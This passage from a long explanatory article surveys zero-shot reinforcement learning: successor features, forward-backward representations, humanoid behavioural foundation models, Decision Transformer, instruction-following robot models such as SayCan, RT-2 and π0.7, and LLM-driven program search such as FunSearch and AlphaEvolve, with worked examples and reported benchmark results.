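Some rewards don't fit this format. Suppose the robot should earn 1 for bringing coffee and mail on the same trip and nothing otherwise. A trip with only coffee must earn 0, so w₁ is 0, and likewise w₂ is 0. But then a trip with both also earns 0. A third feature that counts double deliveries would fix this, but the robot would have to learn how many each policy makes, which is a build-time change.

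André Barreto and colleagues introduced successor features in 2017. They built on Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which has one feature for each state and so counts the expected visits to every state. Any reward that depends only on the state can be written as a weighted sum of these features, but a world with many states requires far too many of them.

### Getting new behaviour from old policies

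An agent with several stored policies could find the best one for a new reward and follow it. Barreto and colleagues proposed something better, called generalised policy improvement, which compares the policies again at every step and for every action:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return under the new reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy i. If these values are correct, then from every state the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy.

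It can also do things that no stored policy does. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor has the successor features of two policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. The new reward is 1 for every step that ends in cell 3, where neither policy ever stops. From cell 3, staying and then following either policy earns 1. Stepping left and then following the rightward policy earns 0.9, because the agent returns to cell 3 one step later. So the agent stays, and makes the same choice at every later step. The corridor's conditioned policy, trained on the same two destinations, couldn't be given this task.

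The method fails if the stored policies are too limited. If the agent has only the rightward policy and the reward is in cell 1, it can't reach the reward from cell 3 by taking one step and then walking right, so every action looks worthless. Di Ventura and colleagues give a general bound on the loss, which grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has a trained policy. Errors in ψ and any part of the reward that the features can't express add to the loss.

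Borsa and colleagues replaced the stored set with one network, ψ(s, a, w), which takes the weights w as an input and learns a policy for each setting of them. But someone still has to choose the features, which determine the rewards the system can represent.

### Learning the features and the policies together

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, avoid this choice. The method trains two networks that each output a list of d numbers. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a code z that stands for a task. The backward network B takes a possible future state s′. Training makes the dot product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) predict the discounted number of times the policy for z will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data.

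To train the networks, the program draws a random code z, a recorded step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and an unrelated state s′ from the data. It then reduces the average of

[F(sₜ, aₜ, z) · B(s′) − γF(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, z) · B(s′)]² − 2F(sₜ, aₜ, z) · B(sₜ₊₁)

The squared part makes the predicted visits from one state agree with those from the next. The last part raises the prediction for the state that came next. To keep training stable, older copies of the networks compute the term after the minus sign in the brackets. The data contains no rewards. The policy for z picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, and the action aₜ₊₁ in the formula comes from that policy.

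When a user supplies a reward function r, the program applies it to a sample of stored states and computes

z = E[B(s) r(s)]

This works because the return from a state is the sum of all future visits, each multiplied by its reward. F doesn't depend on s′, so the program can add up B(s′) × r(s′) once and use the result, z, in every state. If the goal is to reach a single state g, z is B(g).

In the corridor, five numbers are enough for a perfect encoding. B can give each cell a list with a 1 in that cell's position and 0s elsewhere, which makes z the list of the five rewards, apart from a constant factor. With fewer than five numbers, some information is lost. For example, if B gave cells 1 and 2 the same list, and both were equally common in the data, a reward of 1 in cell 1 and −1 in cell 2 would cancel out, and z would be the same as for no reward.

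Touati and Ollivier proved that if the product of F and B predicts the visits exactly for every z, the policy for z is optimal for any reward function whose code is z. But in a continuous world, an exact match requires infinitely long lists, as Touati, Rapin and Ollivier point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022). With lists of d numbers, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of B's d outputs. Other rewards are approximated, and the approximation may be poor.

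Di Ventura and colleagues measured the errors in a small grid of four rooms with 104 positions. Longer lists made the factorisation more accurate but increased the networks' learning errors. Successor features with stored policies had different weaknesses, but the total error was similar for all the methods.

### How much performance carries over?

Touati and colleagues compared this method with TD3, a standard algorithm, on 13 simulated tasks. Both learned from the same recordings of exploratory behaviour, but TD3 trained separately for each task, using that task's rewards. With good recordings, the forward-backward agent reached 85 per cent of TD3's performance, even though it received the reward only after training.

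This is a proper measure of retained performance, but the 85 per cent is an average over familiar kinds of task. TD3 also couldn't collect more data, so a specialist with access to the environment might have beaten both. Plan2Explore retained a similar share on other tasks, but it had to train a new policy for each reward.

The same experiments tested ten ways of choosing features for the successor-feature method. One of them, which favours features that change slowly as the agent moves, also came close to TD3. Several others gave inconsistent results, including features trained to reconstruct the state, which suggests that features can describe a state well without capturing the information needed for a future reward.

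Poor data causes a more basic failure. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that forward-backward networks overestimate the value of actions missing from their data. In a maze task, their predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, while their scores stayed low. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward action from the data and asked for policies to reach two goals. The standard method reached neither goal, but a version that lowers the value of actions missing from the data reached both. Its advantage was larger with smaller datasets.

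The code for the reward, z, can also be wrong. In Jeen's tests, noise in the observations given to B made the agent misidentify its task, while noise in those given to F and the policy made it misidentify its state. Rare rewards can also cause errors, because researchers often compute z from about 5,000 random states. If only one stored state in 10,000 earns a reward, the sample has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no rewarded states, and z would then be zero.

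After computing z, the agent treats the reward as certain. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly*, from 2025, explains that the policy then goes to the place where the estimated reward is highest and stays there if it can. This is optimal only if there is no doubt about the reward, and the framework has no way to represent uncertainty about it.

### Is the training really free of rewards?

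The recordings contain no rewards, but the policy still trains on tasks, because each random z stands for a reward function that it learns to maximise. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore call the method "pseudo reward-free". HILP, which Sobal and colleagues reversed to escape a chaser, is also pseudo reward-free because it trains on random directions across its map.

They also argue that this is hard to avoid. A system can learn about policies without any reward, but to guarantee the best policy for a new reward, it must search through what it has learned, unless training has already linked each code to the best policy for it. One recent method seems to learn without rewards and still skip the search. It learns only where the recorded behaviour leads, then improves on that behaviour by one step for each reward. It can't guarantee the best policy, for the same reason that an agent with only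 the rightward policy can't find a reward in cell 1.

The result is nontrivial despite this objection, because nobody has to list the tasks in advance and the program doesn't deliberately train on the test rewards. But the network has practised on a particular family of rewards, and the choice of family affects how well it performs.

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show that the usual choice is a poor one. Most programs draw z from all directions equally, although a robot's body allows only a small range of behaviour. Most random rewards then barely distinguish one policy from another. For a random task of fixed size, the expected variance in return between policies is

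(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where each λ is the variance of the policies' feature totals in one direction. Suppose behaviour varies in only three directions, with a variance of 1 in each. With 50 dimensions the result is 0.06, and with 1,000 it is 0.003, which random errors in training can easily drown out.

Their remedy is to take short stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the features along each one and use the direction of the total as a training task. This improved scores in 13 of 15 comparisons, by 20 per cent on average. At 750 or 1,000 dimensions, the ordinary methods failed almost completely on two of three simulated robots, while the new version remained fairly stable. Mixing the random tasks back in generally worsened the results.

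So the network got better at useful rewards by practising on a narrower range of rewards. The tests also suited this approach, since they involved behaviour like walking, running and jumping, which such recordings are likely to contain. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect behaviour that is possible but rare in the data. A reward for a strange but feasible movement would be a harder test of whether the network can pursue any objective.

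### Objectives that no reward function expresses

Even a perfect forward-backward network can only handle objectives that add up rewards over time. Suppose we want a machine to press each of two buttons half the time, at random. If one button earns more reward, the machine will press only that one. If both earn the same, every mix of presses is equally good, so the reward doesn't favour the even, random mix we want.

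*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for unpredictable actions during training. The length of z then controls how random the policy is, from completely random at zero to settling on the best action as the length approaches 1. To switch to an unusual objective, the program searches for a code without changing the weights. It samples codes, estimates which states and actions each code's policy would lead to, and keeps the code that scores best.

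In a simple environment where the agent makes only one choice, the ordinary and soft versions both scored 0.99 on standard rewards. On an objective of exploring as widely as possible, the ordinary version scored 0.37 and the soft one 0.90. On an objective with a constraint, they scored 0.00 and 0.65, though there were only three training runs and the soft version's result varied greatly between them. Bagatella and colleagues also prove that the soft version contains a nearly optimal policy for any smooth objective of this kind, but the proof assumes perfect training and does not establish whether a search will find that policy.

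### From simulated bodies to real robots

Researchers call large versions of these systems behavioural foundation models. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) traces the term to work on agents that could imitate a behaviour after very few demonstrations. Meta's model for a simulated humanoid, Meta Motivo, can imitate a movement, reach a pose or maximise a reward without retraining. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains that earlier methods struggled with such complex bodies because unguided exploration rarely produced useful data. The paper's method addresses this by keeping the policies close to recordings of human movement.

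In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. They trained one policy in simulation, using 40 human motion recordings of several minutes each, and varied the simulated robot's weight, friction and other properties so that the policy would also work on the physical robot. They report that it can follow movements, reach poses and pursue rewards there without retraining.

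In simulation, a version with complete information about the robot's state averaged 299 points on the reward tasks. The version for the real robot, which relies on what its sensors can measure, averaged 222, and 207 in a different simulator. These scores are 26 and 31 per cent lower than the first, which shows how much realistic conditions reduce performance.

Only part of this robot's objective can change at run time. During training, the policy maximises the sum

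F · z + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R

The first term represents the task. Q_D measures how human the movements look, and Q_R penalises unsafe ones, such as pushing a joint to its limit. Both preferences are stored in the weights, so changing z doesn't remove them. If a new reward favoured an awkward, inhuman crawl, the policy would probably compromise between that reward and these preferences. This is sensible for an expensive robot, but it means the policy favours some rewards over others.

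When the first attempt at a task isn't good enough, Li and colleagues can search for a better code, z, by testing candidates in the simulator. This doesn't change the network, but the result is no longer zero-shot.

Large collections of recorded movement aren't readily available for four-legged robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) found that a forward-backward agent left to collect its own data kept returning to a narrow range of behaviour and dragged its feet. A penalty for unnatural movement stopped the dragging but made exploration worse, perhaps because standing still was the easiest way to avoid the penalty. The researchers then directed the agent towards states it had rarely visited. This improved its scores on new rewards in simulation, and the policies worked on a real robot without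 further training.

### Asking for a higher score

Return-conditioned policies also take a number related to reward as an input, but they offer a much smaller choice of objectives. Two research groups proposed them in 2019, and the best-known example is Decision Transformer, from 2021. It trains on recordings in which each step is labelled with the total reward still to come. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the recent states, actions and labels. At run time the user enters a desired total, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the office robot's reward is one point per coffee and the user asks for ten, the label is six after four deliveries.

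Changing the request from ten coffees to three changes how much coffee the robot should deliver. It can't make the robot deliver mail, because the training recordings weren't labelled with the amount of mail delivered. Requesting zero coffees wouldn't reliably get mail delivered either, because the robot would imitate whatever happened in recordings with no coffee, which might be delivering mail or driving into a wall.

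Decision Transformer reports that its network's scores generally rose with the scores requested. In some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the network could exceed the best score in its training recordings. But requests far above that score are unreliable, because the training contains no examples of them. The method also tends to be poor at joining the good parts of two mediocre recordings, because each step's label reflects how its own recording ended.

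Luck can also mislead a network that learns from recordings to produce the return a user asks for. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, and a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recording with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a network that has learned the data perfectly will gamble when the user asks for 10. It will then earn 1 on average, while a request for 5 would have earned 5. A value function would favour the safe action, because it averages over all the outcomes of an action, including the nine in ten gambles that give nothing.

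## Do robots that take instructions in words follow new ones?

Most people would rather tell a household robot to "put the cup in the sink" than write a reward function for it. Robots can now follow many instructions that were not in their training data, including some that name unfamiliar objects, as long as they have already learned the movements involved. But success rates can overstate how much robots rely on the instructions. When researchers remove the instruction or swap it for another, many robots still do the task that usually goes with the scene.

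### A language model that picks from a list of skills

SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built for a robot with one arm and wheels, has a fixed list of skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". A language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step for the instruction. A value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current state. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

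score = p(useful next step | instruction) × p(success | state)

SayCan then adds that skill to the language model's text and repeats the choice until "done" wins.

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and there is no sponge in view. The numbers below are invented, except that SayCan does fix the chance of success at 1 for putting things down and at 0.1 for "done".

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
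|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| Done | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

If the robot followed the language model alone, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Using the product of the two scores, it looks for a sponge first. Once the sponge is in view, picking it up is much more likely to succeed, so that action scores highest in the next round.

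A new instruction changes only the usefulness column. The chance of success depends on the skill and the state, so unlike AlphaZero's value function, it still applies when the instruction changes. However, the robot can't do anything outside its list of skills. SayCan had no skill for wiping, so it responded to the spill by bringing the user a sponge.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on a real robot with 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84 per cent of the instructions and carried out 74 per cent. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. Without the estimates of success, it chose a correct plan for only 67 per cent in the mock kitchen.

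The researchers also gave the instructions directly to the network that controlled SayCan's skills, which takes short commands as input. It carried out none of them, and only 9 per cent when they replaced each instruction with the most similar known command. The skill network could therefore handle little beyond the phrases it had been trained on, and nearly all of SayCan's flexibility came from the language model.

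When skills for using a drawer were later added to the list, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", although having the language model write a short explanation first helped.

### One network from images and words to movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, has no list of skills. It is a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. (Yu and colleagues' system, by contrast, turned the instruction into a reward function for a planner.)

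In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started from models that Google had trained to answer questions about images from the web. They wrote each robot action as a string of eight numbers, which specify how to move and turn the gripper, how far to open it and whether to stop. This let the models learn to output actions in the same way as words. The robot data came from 13 robots that people had operated in an office kitchen over 17 months. The researchers kept web data in the training so that the models wouldn't lose what they had learned about the world.

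The company Physical Intelligence added an intermediate step in *π0.5* (2025). Given the instruction ℓ and the observation o, the network first writes a subtask ℓ′ and then chooses the movements a:

π(a, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ′) × π(ℓ′ | o, ℓ)

For "clean the bedroom", the subtask might be "pick up the pillow". The movements depend on the subtask and only indirectly on the original instruction, so the network does both jobs that SayCan divides between two models. In tests on real robots, it did better with its own subtasks than with a human expert's, and worst with subtasks from GPT-4, which had not been trained on robot data.

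Other systems still use two models. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a reasoning model supplies the high-level direction for a VLA.

### Five ways for an instruction to be new

An instruction can use new wording, name a new object, be given in a new scene, call for a new combination of known skills, or require a movement the robot never learned. Only some of these change the objective. "Fetch me the cola" and "bring me the cola" have the same objective, even in different kitchens.

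RT-2's tests cover several of these kinds. The table gives percentage success rates on real robots for RT-2's largest version and for RT-1, a much smaller model that learned from the same robot data without web training. Where there are two figures, the first is for easier cases and the second for harder ones.

| What was new | RT-2 | RT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained instructions) | 91 | 92 |
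| Objects | 70 / 62 | 31 / 43 |
| Backgrounds | 96 / 48 | 71 / 9 |
| Surroundings | 63 / 35 | 26 / 14 |
| Symbols ("move apple to 3") | 82 | 16 |
| Reasoning ("pick a healthy drink") | 46 | 16 |
| Recognising people | 53 | 20 |

The first row covers over 200 tasks, and the next three cover over 280. The last three rows cover 38 instructions, which each model attempted five times. The two models did equally well on familiar instructions, so web training helped only with new ones. Size alone doesn't explain the advantage, because a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 averaged 44 per cent success on new objects, backgrounds and surroundings with web training and 9 per cent without it.

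RT-2's tests did not compare it with robots trained for the new instructions, but π0.5's developers made a similar comparison for new homes. They trained one version on data from 104 locations and another with data from the test homes as well. The two did about equally well at household tasks such as making a bed and putting dishes in the sink. Working in an unfamiliar home therefore reduced performance very little, but the tasks were of the same kind as those in training.

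New combinations are harder. Given 15 long requests, such as throwing away a spilled drink and bringing something to clean up with, SayCan planned 11 correctly and completed 7. Most failures came from stopping too early, for example after bringing one object instead of two.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from Physical Intelligence that performed tasks missing from its training data. It loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person talked it through the steps. The person changed the robot's objective at run time, but also did the planning. The developers can also train a higher-level policy on the spoken steps so that the robot does the whole task alone, which is a build-time change.

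On trained tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, π0.7 roughly matched separate models specialised for each task by reinforcement learning. Its training data included recordings of those models doing the tasks, so the comparison shows that one instructed network can hold many skills without much loss, but not how well it would do on a task with no specialised model to copy. Ai and colleagues also concede that with so much training data, it is hard to say how new any instruction is.

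Movements outside the training data remain the clearest limit. Brohan and colleagues report that web training taught RT-2 no new motions. It was poor at wiping with a towel, folding, and gripping objects by the handle. When it had to push a pen, it went to the right object, but the pen rolled off the table. π0.7 is a partial exception. After learning to fold laundry with other robots, it folded a T-shirt with a pair of large, heavy arms that had no laundry in their training data. It did so about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with those arms.

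### High scores that need no words

Most independent stress tests use LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. It has four groups of ten tasks, and good models complete over 90 per cent of them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that such scores largely reflect memorised responses to fixed situations.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes one aspect of the tasks at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. When the instructions were reworded, OpenVLA, a widely used open model, succeeded 23 per cent of the time, and an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time. Newer systems do better. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model with no extra training on the altered tasks succeeded in 1,289 of 1,537 attempts, or 84 per cent, and the system in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 91 per cent.

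But a robot that ignored its instructions would also be unaffected by changes in their wording. To find out whether the words matter, a tester has to remove them or ask for something else. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a test that replaces every instruction with a phrase such as "do something". The table shows that paper's results for π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model with a guidance method added, alongside OpenVLA-OFT's results with altered wording. All figures are percentages from simulation.

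| LIBERO group | Altered wording (OpenVLA-OFT) | "Do something" (π0 with guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| Spatial | 80.5 | 79.0 |
| Long | 87.0 | 69.4 |
| Goal | 53.2 | 5.4 |

The columns come from different models, so the useful comparison is between rows. In the Object group, the robot almost always did the right task without being told which one, because the task could be inferred from the scene. All ten tasks in the Goal group share one scene, so a robot told only to "do something" would have to pick a task at random, and would be right 10 per cent of the time even if it performed every task perfectly. OpenVLA-OFT also had the most trouble with altered wording in this group, where the instruction is most needed to identify the task.

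*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found the same pattern in five VLAs in simulation. When the instruction was missing or wrong, each model tested on both benchmarks succeeded at least twice as often in scenes that made the task obvious as in scenes that didn't. In one test, π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts when the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, and in 26 of 30 with the normal instruction. This result is hard to interpret, because π0.5 may have followed the rest of the instruction and missed only the "not". SayCan's language model also struggled with negation.

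In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), simulated robots in a familiar scene received an instruction for a different task from the usual one. Some reached for the object in the new instruction, while others reached for the object from the usual task. The robots did better on the same instructions in a version of the test with less visual distraction.

Even when an instruction determines which task a robot does, it may not determine whether the robot acts. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained models in the LIBERO Goal scene. With an empty instruction, the robot started moving in every episode, and five of the models often completed a task nobody had asked for. With two versions of GR00T, Nvidia's robot model, the instruction did determine which task the robot carried out, but the robot also started moving when the instruction was impossible to follow.

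A robot can also pass the swap test without understanding where things are. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement regardless of what the camera shows. A robot that has always found the cup on the left and the bowl on the right may have learned only to go left for "cup" and right for "bowl", like the corridor's conditioned policy with its switch. To detect this shortcut, the tester has to move the cup as well as change the words.

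Real-world tests are so far less informative about whether robots follow new instructions. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven universities and other academic institutions compared seven models in over 600 paired trials on real robots. The resulting ranking shows which model people should prefer, but it can't show whether the top model was responding to the instructions or to the scene.

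### Why a network learns to ignore its instructions

Suppose the engineer of the five-cell corridor had painted the walls red whenever the switch was set to 1, and blue whenever it was set to 5. The network could learn to go left when it sees red and right when it sees blue. It would perform perfectly in training without using the switch. If someone then set the switch to 5 in a red corridor, the network would probably go left.

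Robot training data often lets a network predict the action a from the image alone. If every recording at a certain sink shows somebody washing a cup, the image determines the instruction, and p(a | image, words) equals p(a | image). The network can then ignore the words without increasing its training loss. A few exceptions don't change much. If 95 of 100 recordings in a scene show the robot opening a drawer and 5 show it picking up a cup, a network that always opens the drawer is right 95 per cent of the time.

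*LangForce* (2026) compared a model trained with instructions to one trained without them on 24 simulated household tasks. The model with instructions succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time and the one without them 44.6 per cent. Success on a benchmark like this is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

When a robot fails to follow an instruction, its network has usually still registered the words. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the networks' internal activity with over 99 per cent accuracy. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) draws the same distinction between information that a network contains and information that steers its actions. The wording of the training data may also contribute, since *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) notes that instructions in robot datasets are far narrower and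 more repetitive than ordinary speech.

This explanation also fits RT-2's better results. Its training data included many instructions like "move the apple near the can", which can't be inferred just from seeing a counter full of objects. The network had to use the words to choose among the objects, and could then do the same with words that appeared only in its web data.

### What helps

The most direct remedy is training data that pairs each scene with several tasks. *CAST* (2025) creates such data from existing recordings, using a vision-language model to generate other instructions that would have made sense in the same situation, along with matching actions. Training on these additions doubled the success rate in real-world tests of navigation and object handling.

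π0.7 trains on more detailed prompts, which can include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. At run time, a separate image-generating model with web training draws this picture from the instruction, which gives the robot a visual goal much like those of goal-conditioned policies. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 would go against its data. In training, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and moved food from the fridge to the microwave. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. The pictures also helped with unusual instructions such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". All of this took place on real robots, though the developers ran the tests themselves.

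Other methods leave the trained network alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposes comparing the movement that the network chooses with the instruction to the one it would choose without it, then exaggerating the difference. In a simplified form:

guided movement = m(words) + β × [m(words) − m(no words)]

Suppose a drawer is on the robot's left and a cup is on its right. Without an instruction, the network moves the arm 4 centimetres left, towards the drawer. When told to pick up the cup, it moves the arm only 1 centimetre left. With β = 2, the guided movement is −1 + 2 × (−1 + 4) = 5 centimetres to the right. The formula amplifies the instruction's effect enough to reverse the arm's direction. If the instruction had no effect, the term in brackets would be zero and guidance would change nothing.

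*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* describes a gate that keeps a robot still if its first planned movements are nearly the same as they would be with an empty instruction. In simulation, the gate stopped five of the six models from acting on inputs that contained no task. Putting "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of them. However, the gate may also block a valid request if the user asks for the task the robot would have done anyway, because the two sets of movements may match.

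Customers who need a particular task done reliably can also train the model on it. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its commercial service, which lets users fine-tune its latest models on their own data before putting them on their robots.

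## Can program search be pointed at any scoring function?

In program search, a separate program called the evaluator scores every candidate solution, and the search builds on the ones that score best. This makes the objective harder to ignore than it is for a robot, which can ignore its instruction and still succeed if the scene reveals the task. A user can change the objective by writing a new evaluator, without changing the search procedure or its language model. Such systems have matched or beaten the best known results on dozens of mathematical problems and several engineering ones. But each new objective needs a new search, often with a lot of human preparation, and the search can't make progress unless small improvements raise the score.

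### From genetic programming to FunSearch

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies, and breeds the next round mostly from the high scorers. Genetic programming applies this to computer programs. The search uses the objective only to compute scores, so in principle it suits any problem whose solutions can be scored. In practice, somebody had to define the permitted alterations, such as replacing a plus sign with a times sign, and a set that worked well for one problem could be useless for another.

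FunSearch uses a language model to make the alterations. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a system that starts from an evaluator and a simple program. The user usually adds a skeleton, which is fixed code around the one function that the search may change. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two programs from the population, favouring high scores and short code.
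2. It puts them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and adds the empty heading of a version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on test inputs. If the program finishes in time and its output is valid, it joins the population with its score.

FunSearch splits its population of programs into separate "islands" so that one mediocre idea can't take over the whole population. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each cleared island with the best program from a surviving one. The language model's weights never change, so users can give FunSearch a new evaluator without retraining the model.

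AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can alter whole files of code instead of a single short function. It also uses stronger language models and more informative prompts, and needs thousands of model outputs where FunSearch needed millions (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). On mathematical problems, it usually evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of fast trials.

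### One cycle on a packing problem

One of FunSearch's test problems was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. The program's skeleton opens a new bin only when an item fits in none of the open ones. Otherwise, it uses the bin ranked highest by the function that FunSearch evolves. That function starts as best fit, which prefers the bin with the least space left.

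The language model reads this function and writes a new version, which prefers a bin that the item would fill exactly and otherwise the bin with the most space. The evaluator runs both:

| Item | Best fit | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Bin 1 | Bin 1 |
| 5 | Bin 2 | Bin 2 |
| 3 | Bin 1 (1 unit left) | Bin 2 (2 units left) |
| 4 | Bin 2 (1 unit left) | Bin 1 (full) |
| 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 2 (full) |
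| Score | −3 | −2 |

A real evaluator would average over many lists, since a function can do well on one by chance. If the new version still does better, it will appear in more prompts, and the language model may then replace "exactly" with "with at most one unit to spare". The functions FunSearch actually found follow a similar rule, using the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. On the largest of four standard test sets, one of them used 2.47 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while best fit used 4.94 per cent more. On lists of 100,000 items with a different mix of sizes, the figures were 0.03 and 3.79 per cent.

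Now suppose there are always three bins, and the aim is to keep the load of the fullest one as low as possible. The engineer opens all three bins from the start and has the evaluator return minus the fullest bin's load. On the same items, best fit scores −9 and the new version −10, so their ranking reverses. A function that always chooses the emptiest bin scores −7, the best possible score, and the search would favour functions like that.

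Only the search can be pointed at a new scoring function. A finished packing function is as fixed as the corridor policy that always goes right, so a new objective means searching again. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates in its supplement that repeating one of its harder experiments would take about two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

### How often does it match the specialists?

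Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting from simple or random solutions. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Many of the matched results are probably the best possible.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Some earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but they either worked only in arithmetic modulo 2 or couldn't be applied to larger matrices block by block. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all. For 3×3 matrices, it matched the record of 23 multiplications.

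The same system also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It made an important piece of code for training language models 23 per cent faster.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) extended the list of mathematical problems to 67. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas his team, who weren't experts in many of these fields, needed a day or two.

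AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known result on 88 per cent of the problems. That is a demanding test of whether a system still performs well when its objective changes, because the best known result often represents years of specialist work. But the researchers chose problems that suited the tool, so the figure doesn't show how it would do on mathematics in general. AlphaEvolve looks for examples, and many questions require a proof that no better example exists. It found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, but its search could not lower the best proven upper limit, which is 868.

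One problem allows a more direct comparison with a purpose-built method. The task was to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio, and the record was 0.88922. A quick AlphaEvolve run reached 0.8962, and Boyer and Li then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also found gradient-based methods and eventually reached 0.961. The general system got the best result, but nobody gave the specialists' method the same computing budget.

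Google DeepMind (2026) reports further successes, including help with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and better lower bounds for the travelling salesman problem. This is the developer's own account, and a list of successes can't show how often the system failed.

### What people redo for each problem

The search loop and the language model stay the same from one problem to the next, but the evaluator, the starting program and the advice in the prompt change. The people who write these can supply much of the system's competence.

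Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem about small sets of points in a finite plane of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out roughly q log q points. After the researchers told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to build one, it eventually found several. If q is 10,201, and ignoring constant factors, that raises the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million. On another problem, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the known bound of 2.6571 by itself, but it got down to 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt.

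Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led the search to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible if finding out what an evaluator should measure takes much longer than writing a first version.

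Engineering applications need similar preparation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code that computes on encrypted data using Google's chips. A programmer first has to supply expert instructions, an example program and an evaluator.

### What each part contributes

Ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, give some idea of how much the fixed parts matter. FunSearch's developers ran theirs on a search for a particular collection of 3,003 vectors. The complete system found the full collection in two of five runs. The other versions did worse:

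| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full collection |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2 of 5 |
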